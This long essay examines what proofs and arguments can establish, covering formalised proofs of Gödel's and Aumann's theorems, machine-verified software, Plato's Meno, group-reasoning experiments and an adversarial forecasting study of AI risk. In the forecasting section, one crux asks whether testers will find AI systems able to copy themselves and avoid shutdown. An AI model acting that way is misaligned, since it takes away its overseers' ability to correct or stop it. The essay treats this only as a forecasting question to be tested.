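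Even philosophers who accept the conclusion disagree about what the computer results show. Modal collapse means that God could not have made a different world and that nobody could ever have acted differently. Most theologians would take this as a reason to give up one of Scott's axioms. Spinoza would have accepted modal collapse, since he argued in the *Ethics* that things could not have turned out any other way, a view Leibniz worked hard to avoid.

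Still, the formal analysis was useful. It exposed a contradiction in Gödel's work that readers had missed for decades, and it made clear what each axiom commits people to. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo claim only to have partially fulfilled Leibniz's hope, and they leave discussion of the axioms to people. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller likewise leaves further study of the new variants to theologians and philosophers.

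### Proving moral theorems

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane makes a more general point about axioms, which would apply even if theology was a poor choice and Gödel's axioms are unusually obscure. *Moral Epistemology* (Clarke-Doane, 2014) starts from James Rachels's remark that mathematics has proofs while ethics has no comparable way of finding out moral facts. Clarke-Doane answers that a mathematical proof shows only that a theorem is true if the axioms are, and that anyone can derive moral conclusions from axioms in the same way.

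For example, if we take as axioms that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit and that buying factory-farmed meat does this, it follows that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. Lean would accept this derivation, but it would also accept a derivation of the opposite conclusion from different axioms.

Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1907 that mathematical axioms are often more doubtful than the theorems people derive from them. This counts against a reply Rachels might make, that mathematical axioms are self-evident and moral ones are not. Clarke-Doane illustrates Russell's point with the axiom of replacement in set theory. Roughly, if a rule assigns an object to each member of a set, then the assigned objects also form a set. The axiom has some startling consequences about enormous infinite sets, and Clarke-Doane thinks people accept it because it also yields results they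 already find plausible. Putnam said much the same about the axiom of choice. Moral philosophers often work in a similar way, looking for principles that fit their judgements about particular cases and revising either when the two conflict. They call this method reflective equilibrium.

Clarke-Doane also disputes the more promising reply that mathematicians at least agree on their axioms. Hermann Weyl rejected a principle on which calculus depends, that any non-empty collection of real numbers with an upper bound has a lowest one. Edward Nelson rejected induction and even the axiom that every whole number has a successor. George Boolos was not convinced that every set has a set of all its subsets. Few people hold such views, but Clarke-Doane argues that what matters is the proportion who disagree among those with a serious opinion about which axioms are true. Most mathematicians have no such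 opinion, and disputes among those who do are notorious. We also can't easily blame these disputes on self-interest or religion, as we often can with moral disputes. Everyone agrees that 1 + 1 = 2, but nearly everyone also agrees that it is wrong to burn babies for fun, and we can't derive much from either claim.

This seems right about the most general axioms, but disputes over them affect less of mathematics than it suggests. Someone who rejects the axiom of choice can still check Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by multiplying it out. But if you reject one of Gödel's five axioms, his proof no longer establishes its conclusion.

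Mathematicians can also avoid the question by stating their results conditionally, as "this follows from the Peano axioms". People who disagree about whether numbers really exist can then usually agree that the infinitude of the primes follows from the axioms in ordinary logic. In *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, a commentary on a lecture by the mathematician Emily Riehl, Clarke-Doane argues that even this agreement can fail, because what follows from what can depend on the logic one uses to check. Some philosophers, for instance, think that extremely large numbers do not exist, and one can construct cases in which they would deny that a particular very long string of symbols is a proof. Clarke-Doane asks why such disputes are so rare, and argues that proof cannot be the explanation, since people must agree on a logic before they can agree on a proof.

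Nelson's own career suggests that this deeper agreement is robust. In 2011 he announced that he had derived a contradiction from the Peano axioms. Terence Tao found an error in the argument, and Nelson withdrew it within days. They held very different views about numbers but readily agreed that the derivation failed. Clarke-Doane could say that this agreement is what needs explaining, but someone who wants to imitate mathematics needs only to be able to rely on it.

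Conditional results aren't much use in theology. A person who wants to know whether God exists learns little from a proof that God exists if necessary existence is positive and Gödel's other axioms hold. Results of this form are useful in some other fields.

### A theorem in economics and one in physics

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree" if they started with the same probabilities and correctly updated them on whatever each has learned. If each person's current probability for, say, rain tomorrow is common knowledge (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), the two probabilities are equal.

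The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge and groups them by what Ann might have learned. If her probability of rain is 70% in every group, it is 70% over all the situations together. Grouping the same situations by what Bob might have learned gives his probability, say 60%, over all of them. Since Ann and Bob started with the same probabilities, the overall probability cannot be both 70% and 60%.

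In early 2026 Axiom Math, the company that later formalised the classification of finite simple groups, tried to formalise Aumann's proof in Lean and found a gap. According to Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Aumann had stated an assumption that he never proved. Scott Kominers of Harvard, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked his colleagues about the assumption. They thought it made sense and that Aumann knew it.

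The missing step was one that experts found obvious and nobody had written down, much like many of the gaps in the classification, and the theorem survived, so "broken" is too strong a word. Aaronson reports in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that Kominers and a group from Axiom have now formalised the proof. The Lean files in Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* include a version that people tidied by hand.

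Lean cannot check whether real people start with the same probabilities. But economists can learn from the theorem without believing its premises. People do disagree in full knowledge of each other's opinions, so at least one premise must be false of them, and economists can investigate which. Philosophers have also built examples in which people can still disagree under slightly weaker assumptions.

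The physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith found a more serious error in a 2006 paper on the two Higgs doublet model, a popular proposal for extending the standard theory of particle physics. The model's potential energy has to be stable, meaning that it never falls below some limit, and physicists usually cite the 2006 paper for the conditions under which this holds. Tooby-Smith chose the paper because he expected it to be easy to formalise and probably correct, but its main theorem about stability turned out to be false (*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, 2026).

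The energy has the form *rA* + *r*²*B*, where *r* is the overall strength of the fields, and *A* and *B* depend only on how the fields are arranged relative to each other. The 2006 theorem relies on the claim that the energy is stable if, for every arrangement, either *B* is positive, or *B* is zero and *A* is not negative. That condition does guarantee a lower limit for each arrangement. If *B* is positive and *A* is negative, for example, the energy never falls below −*A*²/(4*B*).

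But the limit can be different for each arrangement. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, some arrangements at a small angle θ from a special one have *A* of about −θ and *B* of about θ⁴/4. Their lowest energy is about −1/θ², or −100 for θ = 0.1 and −10,000 for θ = 0.01. It keeps falling as θ shrinks, so no single limit works for all arrangements. Cauchy had made the same kind of mistake in his theorem about sums of continuous functions.

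As far as Tooby-Smith knows, this is the first non-trivial error that anyone has found in a physics paper by formalising it. He worries that there are many more, since this was one of the first research papers that anyone tried to formalise. One paper is too small a sample to estimate how many. He expects this error to do little damage, because it affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the *r*² term.

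Tooby-Smith did not need any axioms of physics for this. Physlib, the Lean library he contributes to, takes whatever starting point physicists use in a paper and derives the consequences. Nobody knows whether nature follows the two Higgs doublet model. Physicists want to know what the model implies so that they can compare it with experiments, and a false theorem could make them reject a good version of the model or keep a bad one.

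### What a software proof covers

Formal proof's largest success outside mathematics has been in software. Programmers normally look for bugs by testing. One common method is fuzzing, in which a computer runs a program on enormous numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes. Testing has the same weakness as checking Pólya's conjecture up to 1,500. The number of possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so no tester can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

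Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem took existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries and had Claude prove that the compiled test programs never fail. The proofs come to about 180 million lines for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

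These theorems are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 specific entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A library could still have other bugs, such as returning a wrong answer without crashing. The narrowness is also part of why the project worked. "Secure" and "well written" are about as vague as "positive", but the existing tests already defined what counted as a failure, so nobody had to agree on what good software is.

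More ambitious properties require longer definitions. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is that past messages stay secret if someone later steals the keys. Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. But people do have to check the roughly 26,000 lines the proofs rest on, which describe the processor and the desired properties.

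*What the Proofs Assume* lists what the correctness proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, takes for granted. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor are correct, as are 1,200 lines that start the system up. It also assumes that the hardware works as its makers advertise and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. A separate proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes. A cosmic ray can also flip a bit in memory despite the proofs. seL4's developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead, because they "are much more likely to cause problems".

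Engineers can address such worries by reading the 340 lines, shielding the memory, or measuring whether timing leaks information. Sometimes they find that an assumption was false. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching, and found 11 bugs in it, as well as a bug in the model of the RISC-V processor on which its own theorems depended. Engineers can correct such a model because the RISC-V standard specifies what each instruction should do, and they can run the instruction on a chip and compare. Theologians have no similar way to check whether necessary existence is positive. In ethics, judgements about particular cases can partly serve as a check, as in reflective equilibrium, but people who disagree about a moral principle often disagree about the cases too.

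## Plato's Meno: what Socratic questioning can establish

Anyone who dislikes Gödel's conclusion can reject one of his axioms. The Greek philosopher Socrates, who died in 399 BC, seems to have avoided this problem by arguing only from people's own answers. In Socratic questioning, you ask someone what they believe, get them to agree to further claims, and then show them what follows. We know the method mainly from the dialogues of his follower Plato. In one of these, the *Meno*, Socrates uses it on a problem in geometry and on the question of what virtue is, with very different results.

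### Doubling a square

Meno, a young aristocrat, has failed to define virtue. He argues that the search is pointless because you don't need to look for something you already know, and you won't recognise something you don't know when you find it. Socrates responds by questioning a boy enslaved in Meno's household who has never been taught geometry.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides 2 feet long. The boy works out that its area is 4 square feet and that a square twice as large would have an area of 8. Socrates asks how long the sides of that larger square would be, and the conversation continues as follows.

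1. The boy says the sides must be twice as long, which makes them 4 feet. Socrates draws this square, and the boy sees that it contains four squares of the original size. Its area is 16.
2. The boy agrees that the right length is between 2 and 4 feet, and tries 3. But 3 × 3 = 9, which is still not 8.
3. The boy says he does not know. Socrates had told him he could point to the line instead of calculating its length. No whole number or fraction would have been right, because the length is √8, or about 2.83.
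4. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a square of area 4 in half. The tilted square consists of four such halves, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8, and its side is the diagonal of the original square.

The boy agreed at the start that the area must be 8, and he can check each guess by counting and multiplying, so Socrates never has to tell him that a guess is wrong. This also answers Meno's objection, at least in geometry, because the boy knows how to test any line that somebody suggests, even though he does not know which line he is looking for.

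Socrates supplies the right line by drawing the diagonals himself, and the boy mostly says yes. Gregory Vlastos, an influential scholar of Socrates, concluded that refutation can show the boy that he is wrong but "does not begin to bring him to the truth he seeks" (quoted in *Gregory Vlastos' Socrates and Nietzsche's Critique of Metaphysics*). Socrates claims that the boy is recollecting something his soul has always known. A simpler explanation is that the boy followed a short proof that Socrates showed him.

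### The same method applied to virtue

Meno does less well than the boy. At one point he suggests that virtue is wanting fine things and being able to get them. Under questioning, he agrees that getting them unjustly would not be virtue, so he has to add "justly". But he has also agreed that justice is a part of virtue, so his definition now uses the idea it was supposed to explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* calls the search for virtue "open and inconclusive", and at the end of the dialogue Socrates says they still need to find out what virtue is.

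The boy could test his guesses against the required area of 8 square feet, but Meno has no similar test for his answers about virtue. He could answer Socrates by denying that justice is part of virtue, or by insisting that a successful thief has virtue. Other characters in Plato say things nearly as shocking. Socrates could then look for another belief of Meno's that conflicts with the new answer, but neither could settle the matter by counting squares.

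### What a refutation proves

The rules of the method are simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, Socrates's partner must answer every question according to his own beliefs, and the partner judges the outcome. Vlastos described the usual pattern in a 1983 article. Wolfsdorf (2013), in *Socratic Philosophizing*, illustrates it with an argument from another dialogue, the *Charmides*:

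1. Charmides claims that sound-mindedness is restraint.
2. He agrees that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing.
3. He agrees that restraint is not always a fine thing.
4. Claims 2 and 3 imply that sound-mindedness is not restraint.
5. Socrates and Charmides conclude that claim 1 is false.

The last step does not follow. The argument shows only that claims 1, 2 and 3 cannot all be true, so Charmides could keep his definition and decide that restraint is always a fine thing after all. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus", from the Greek word for refutation. Potter points out in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* (1993) that in the *Protagoras* Socrates himself asks which of two conflicting statements they should give up. He then gives up the one Protagoras had proposed.

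Someone who resolves a contradiction by giving up a true belief to protect a false one may end up with consistent beliefs but less knowledge than before. Davidson therefore says in *Plato's Philosopher* that making our beliefs consistent "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge".

Vlastos's solution was that Socrates relied on two assumptions:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that imply its opposite.
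- (B) Socrates's own moral beliefs are consistent.

If Socrates had a false moral belief, then by (A) he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, so his beliefs would be inconsistent. If (B) is true and his moral beliefs are consistent, they must all be true. Then whenever someone's claim conflicts with moral premises that Socrates accepts, the claim must be false. If the other person gives up a premise instead, then by (A) they have other beliefs that Socrates can use against the claim.

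Vlastos thought Socrates believed (A) because it had always proved true in his experience. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith replied that experience could not have supported it. As Wolfsdorf explains, (A) is about true beliefs, but each refutation reveals only that some beliefs conflict, not which of them are true. Brickhouse and Smith also noticed a gap in the derivation. (A) does not require the true beliefs to be moral ones, so Socrates could have a false moral belief that conflicts only with his beliefs about other things. His moral beliefs would then be consistent, as (B) requires, even though one of them was false.

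Richard Kraut denied that there was a problem to solve, because every argument has some premises that nobody has argued for, and Socrates chose ones that seemed obviously true. In his reply, Vlastos largely accepted this and conceded that there was no evidence for (A) in any of these dialogues except the *Gorgias*.

Kraut is right that an argument can rest on unargued premises, since mathematical proofs do too. But to refute a claim, the premises have to be more credible than the claim itself. Benson (2009) argues in *Socratic Method* that Socrates requires only that the other person believe the premises, and that person believes the claim too. On this view, a refutation shows that people lack the knowledge they thought they had, but cannot show which of their beliefs is false.

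Socratic questioning worked better in geometry because the boy was much surer that 4 × 4 = 16 than that doubling the side doubles the area, so he had no trouble deciding which to give up. Charmides had no such reason to trust his view of restraint more than his definition of it.

The method had limited success even at exposing ignorance. Benson counts 21 people in Plato's Socratic dialogues whose claim to some wisdom Socrates examines. None turns out to have it, but only seven admit their ignorance. The conversation continues after this admission only with Meno and the boy.

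### Asking Plato's questions again

Four researchers in Buenos Aires adapted the geometry lesson into 50 questions in everyday Argentine Spanish and asked them aloud to 37 adults and 21 adolescents. If someone made the same mistake as Plato's boy, the experimenter continued with the questions that correct it. Anyone who answered correctly skipped them. The researchers reported the results in *From ancient Greece to modern education* (Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues, 2011) and gave more detail in *¿Qué podemos aprender hoy de experimentar con el diálogo socrático ...?* (Pezzatti, Battro and colleagues, 2013).

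On average, people gave the boy's answer 93.7% of the time, and on 28 of the questions everybody did. Most of the questions only call for a yes or a no, which makes this agreement less remarkable. The two questions on which the boy guessed wrong are more informative. When asked for the side of the double square, 55% said it would be twice as long, while 41% answered correctly. Of the 26 people who reached the later question, 12 said 3 feet, as the boy had. Most of the others saw that 3 × 3 is too much and suggested 2.5, whose square is only 6.25. So the boy's mistakes are common, even among adults who have finished secondary school. Battro (2012), in *Neurosciences and the human person*, mentions that a colleague in Shanghai got similar results with Chinese students.

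At the end, the researchers showed participants a square of a different size and asked them to double it. Twelve of the 21 adolescents and 12 of the 37 adults failed. Together they made up 41% of participants, and they had agreed to every step of the lesson a few minutes earlier. Some of those who succeeded may have already known the answer, since 24 people had got it right at the start. Those who had followed the boy's path most closely were the least likely to succeed, but this does not mean that the questions harmed them, because people who make the boy's mistakes probably know less geometry to begin with.

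In a later experiment, *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017) turned the dialogue into a 40-minute class for 41 teenagers at a science camp, while a control group of 40 did a quiet activity. Afterwards, 57% of the pupils who had taken the class could double a square, and none of the control group could. The 57% excludes nine pupils who could not answer the last question of the lesson, and counting them as failures brings the figure below half. The pupils who succeeded had learned something general, because they also solved 63% of a set of other problems involving diagonals, such as halving a square. The control group solved 11% of these and the unsuccessful pupils 17%. The experiment shows that the lesson taught some pupils a great deal, but it did not compare questioning with explaining the answer.

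Plato would probably not have been surprised that so many people failed. Right after the lesson, he has Socrates say that the boy's new opinions are "like a dream" and that the boy will understand them properly only if people ask him the same questions repeatedly and in different forms.

### Proof as a conversation with a sceptic

Socratic questioning may still be closer to mathematical proof than its poor results on virtue suggest. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues that proof descends from a kind of dialogue and still works like one. A prover tries to establish a conclusion from premises that a sceptic has granted. The sceptic may ask why any step follows or offer a counterexample. The two compete but also cooperate, because the sceptic's questions must be fair and help the prover improve the argument. A published proof is the prover's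 side of this conversation, including answers to the sceptic's likely questions.

If Dutilh Novaes is right, proof is itself a dialogue under strict rules, so people who argue by question and answer are not imitating it. This would explain why each step must hold without exception, since one exception would give the sceptic a counterexample, and why the steps are small enough for the sceptic to follow. It would also explain why a prover can start from premises that neither party believes, since the sceptic only has to grant them for the sake of argument.

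Reductio ad absurdum, in which one assumes a claim and derives a contradiction from it, shows how close Socratic questioning is to mathematical proof. We can use it to prove that the side of the boy's double square is not a fraction. If it were, half of it would also be a fraction, which we could write as *a*/*b* in lowest terms.

1. The whole side has square 8, so half of it has square 2. Therefore *a*² = 2*b*².
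2. So *a*² is even, which means that *a* is even. Write *a* = 2*c*.
3. Then 4*c*² = 2*b*², so *b*² = 2*c*², and *b* is even as well.
4. But *a* and *b* cannot both be even if *a*/*b* is in lowest terms.

Like Charmides, we have a set of claims that cannot all be true. But everything except our assumption is ordinary arithmetic, so we know to give up the assumption. In *Dialectical refutations and reductio ad absurdum*, Dutilh Novaes (2015) likewise distinguishes a reductio, which establishes that a claim is false, from a Socratic refutation, which shows only that several claims conflict. She suggests that reductio developed out of refutation.

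The historical evidence for this is thin. Dutilh Novaes cites research on the role of speech and debate in early Greek mathematics, but acknowledges that few texts survive and that scholars disagree about whether philosophers influenced mathematicians or the reverse. Her claim that the influence is "not completely unreasonable to suppose" seems about right.

We can test the rest of the thesis on mathematicians who work alone. Aberdein (2020), in *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice*, discusses Andrew Wiles, who worked by himself for years on Fermat's Last Theorem. His proof had a gap, which he closed with the help of Richard Taylor. This fits the thesis well. But Aberdein also cites interviews in which every mathematician remembered results that had gone wrong, sometimes when they were just trying to write them up. Dutilh Novaes can say that people writing a proof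 are arguing with an imagined sceptic. That is plausible, but if an imagined sceptic always counts, it is hard to see how any solitary work could be evidence against the thesis.

Alpöge's machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for the thesis. The maintainers of Lean certified it a day after its release, before anyone had questioned its steps one by one. Lean's kernel does part of the sceptic's job by rejecting any step that no rule justifies, but it does not look for counterexamples, and there is nobody to persuade. It seems that a proof can be reliable without a sceptic once the rules are exact enough. The thesis may therefore explain why people developed proofs with small steps that allow no exceptions better than it explains what makes such proofs reliable today.

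The experiments in Argentina suggest that human sceptics have a limit too. A conversation tests a proof only if the sceptic looks for reasons to disagree. In the *Meno*, Socrates is the prover, even though he asks the questions. The boy is supposed to be the sceptic, but he agrees to almost everything. The modern participants did too, and many of them could not use what they had agreed to. Voevodsky's readers were also too willing to accept a familiar-looking argument.

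### Callard's defence of conversation

The philosopher Agnes Callard makes a broader case for Socratic conversation in *Open Socrates* (2025). She focuses mainly on questions about how to live, where our answers are hard to examine because we already rely on them. For example, a parent who wonders whether raising children is worthwhile cannot stop being a parent while working out the answer.

Callard thinks another person can help for two reasons. One is that we cannot see our own current mistakes. I can say that I used to believe something false, or that you do now, but once I see that a belief of mine is false, I no longer hold it in the same way. Someone else can see the mistake while I am still making it. The other is that believing truths and avoiding errors are different goals. Someone who wants to believe as many truths as possible should accept ideas readily, while someone who wants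 to avoid every error should accept almost none. In a Socratic conversation, one person proposes answers and the other tries to refute them, so neither has to pursue both goals at once.

This division of labour resembles the one between prover and sceptic, but one person can also do both jobs. A mathematician may guess in the morning that a statement is true and look for counterexamples in the afternoon. Callard's point about blind spots is stronger, since authors are bad at finding their own errors. Yet a second person may have the same blind spot, as when Kapranov and Voevodsky discussed an objection to their false theorem and convinced each other that it did not apply.

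Callard could fairly answer that they were both defending the theorem, so neither was playing Socrates. But even a determined opponent can only show Meno that his beliefs about virtue conflict. Meno still has to decide which belief to give up, and his opponent may be no better at choosing than he is. Psychologists have run experiments with small groups to test when discussion leads people to the right answer.

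## Argument in groups: from a logic puzzle to disputed forecasts

Many of these experiments use the selection task, a puzzle that the English psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"?

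Most people choose E and 4, or only E. The right answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule doesn't say that even numbers need vowels. The K doesn't matter either, since the rule is only about vowels. The right cards are the ones that might be counterexamples, whereas people who pick the 4 are looking for a case that fits the rule.

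### Groups against individuals

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 143 American students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 3 (9%) got it right. The others worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 15 of these groups (75%) agreed on the right cards.

Groups would do better than individuals even if they only copied their best member. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle, a group of six has a 43% chance (1 − 0.91⁶) of including at least one person who can solve it. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because some groups found the right answer even though every member started with a wrong one.

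Later studies found smaller gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites one study in which 9% of individuals and 50% of groups were right, and another in which 20% and 63% were. The gain was smaller still in the largest dataset, *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), in which 500 small groups discussed the puzzle in an online chat. The share of participants who were right rose from 11% before the discussion to 33% after it. Nearly all the participants were paid crowd workers. In 18 pilot groups of university volunteers, the share rose from 19% to 57%, so differences in effort probably explain part of the gap.

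Agreement was a poor sign that these online groups had found the answer. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reanalysed 100 of them. Everyone ended up with the right cards in 11 groups and with the same wrong cards in 13. These counts include people who never wrote a message, so they understate how often those who took part all agreed. Shao also replayed the discussions with AI agents, each starting from one participant's first answer. When the cards showed words instead of letters and numbers, agents running in a model's reasoning mode almost always agreed, but in 74% of the groups they agreed on wrong cards.

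### Arguments or confidence

A group might adopt the right answer because somebody explains it well, or because the person who knows it sounds confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate these two causes in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*.

They first ran the experiment without a speaker. Online participants read that Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick, and that Paul is married and Patrick is not. They were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married.

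Each participant then read a short argument for the opposite answer, written by someone they knew nothing about. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds, while none of the 19 who had understood the puzzle did. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer were about as likely to change their minds as those who had been less sure. When the researchers altered the question so that "we can't tell" became correct, the same argument about Linda misled only 1 person in 26, so participants were evidently following the logic and not just responding to the wording.

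In the next experiment, Swiss students solved the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of right answers rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups, at least one member had already solved it alone, and all 11 groups adopted the correct answer. In five of these, a single student persuaded all the others, who had agreed on a different answer. In four, the most confident member had been wrong.

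This perfect record depends on leaving out one group, which rejected its solver's answer because it thought a widower may be neither "married" nor "not married". The objection is reasonable, so Trouche and colleagues could justify excluding the group. Students who were persuaded also didn't always understand the solution. Of the 55 students whose groups got the answer, 31 could solve two new puzzles of the same kind afterwards.

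Confidence was a better predictor of a group's choice in an experiment with 151 French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, groups that included a child who had solved the problem adopted the right answer 14 times out of 15. On a third problem, such groups did so only 8 times out of 13, and a child's confidence predicted the group's choice about as well as being right did. That problem was based on an old puzzle about a man who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, because he pays $140 in total and receives $160, but many people are certain that he makes $10.

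Other researchers have found that confidence matters for adults too. Trouche and colleagues describe a study of easy mathematical problems in which all 24 pairs whose more confident member was right gave the right answer. When the more confident member was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs followed that member. In another study, people who alone had the right answer but lacked confidence often didn't mention it. Trouche and colleagues point out that someone who picks the right option by luck can't defend it, so they counted only people who could justify their answers. That is a fair way to test whether good arguments persuade, but it shows less about how often the people who are right have a good argument and use it. According to Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, few studies have directly observed what group members do, so it remains unclear how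 much they demonstrate their solutions.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions under which a person with the right answer can show the others that it is right:

1. The group agrees on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem.
3. Members who don't have the answer can recognise it when someone presents it.
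4. The member who has it is able and willing to demonstrate it, and has enough time.

Demonstrability is the degree to which a problem meets these conditions. Laughlin found that the more demonstrable a problem is, the fewer members need to start with the right answer for the group to adopt it. In mathematics one is often enough, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". In matters of judgement, such as which of two paintings is better, groups generally adopt an answer only if about two thirds of their members already favour it.

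The conditions explain why it took minutes to settle the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and fifteen years to settle the dispute over Voevodsky's theorem. Almost anyone could recognise that Alpöge's counterexample was correct, but few readers could tell whether Simpson's was. Some mathematical claims are therefore more demonstrable than others. Proof assistants help because they can verify a correct derivation even when no person can.

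Outside mathematics, people may also have reasons not to accept a demonstration. Nate Meikle, who studies teams in organisations, says in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) that he might want the right answer but want to please his boss more.

Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, tested whether "truth wins" still holds when the subject changes. They asked Argentine students, first alone and then in groups, whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from the premises. Some arguments were about everyday facts, and others with the same logical forms were about abortion. Massolo and Traversi concluded that "truth wins" best described the groups when the arguments were about everyday facts, while the majority prevailed when they were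 about abortion.

Their own numbers make this contrast doubtful. When most members start out right, both patterns predict the same outcome, so the groups that can distinguish them are those in which only one member was right. Such groups reached the right answer 27% of the time on facts and 41% of the time (7 of 17) on abortion, so a lone correct member usually lost on either subject. The questions had only two possible answers, so many of these people had probably guessed and couldn't show why they were right. Also, 92% of the students in the second study supported abortion rights, which made it a poor test of how opponents argue.

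### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

A better test of argument between opponents took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly human extinction or an irreversible collapse. Half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events), and half were experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

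During the collaboration, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, many participants said that even these small changes were not due to the arguments they had heard.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely, with both giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Their estimates of the chance that AI would do severe harm of some kind within a thousand years were fairly close too, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

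In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the participants lacked an agreed system of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group gave those arguments more weight, and started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. A better theoretical argument won't persuade someone who doubts such arguments in general, just as a more careful derivation from Gödel's axioms won't persuade someone who rejects the axioms.

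They also lacked information, because nobody yet knows what will happen by 2100. The participants therefore searched for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap by only about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

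Most of these questions are still open, so it is too early to say which side forecast better. The closest evidence comes from a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022 with 169 people. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. This should make the sceptics less confident in their judgement of how fast AI changes. It is only weak evidence about catastrophe, since people can underestimate AI's progress and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

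### Two theories of consciousness

The institute's project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to design a test of their views. Scientists have an advantage over forecasters here because they can run an experiment and get the result within a few years. In April 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published such a test of two theories of consciousness in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each one predicted.

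According to global neuronal workspace theory, you become conscious of something when your brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of unified causal structure, which its supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the brain. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

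The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, and the researchers didn't find this. Each theory also got some predictions right.

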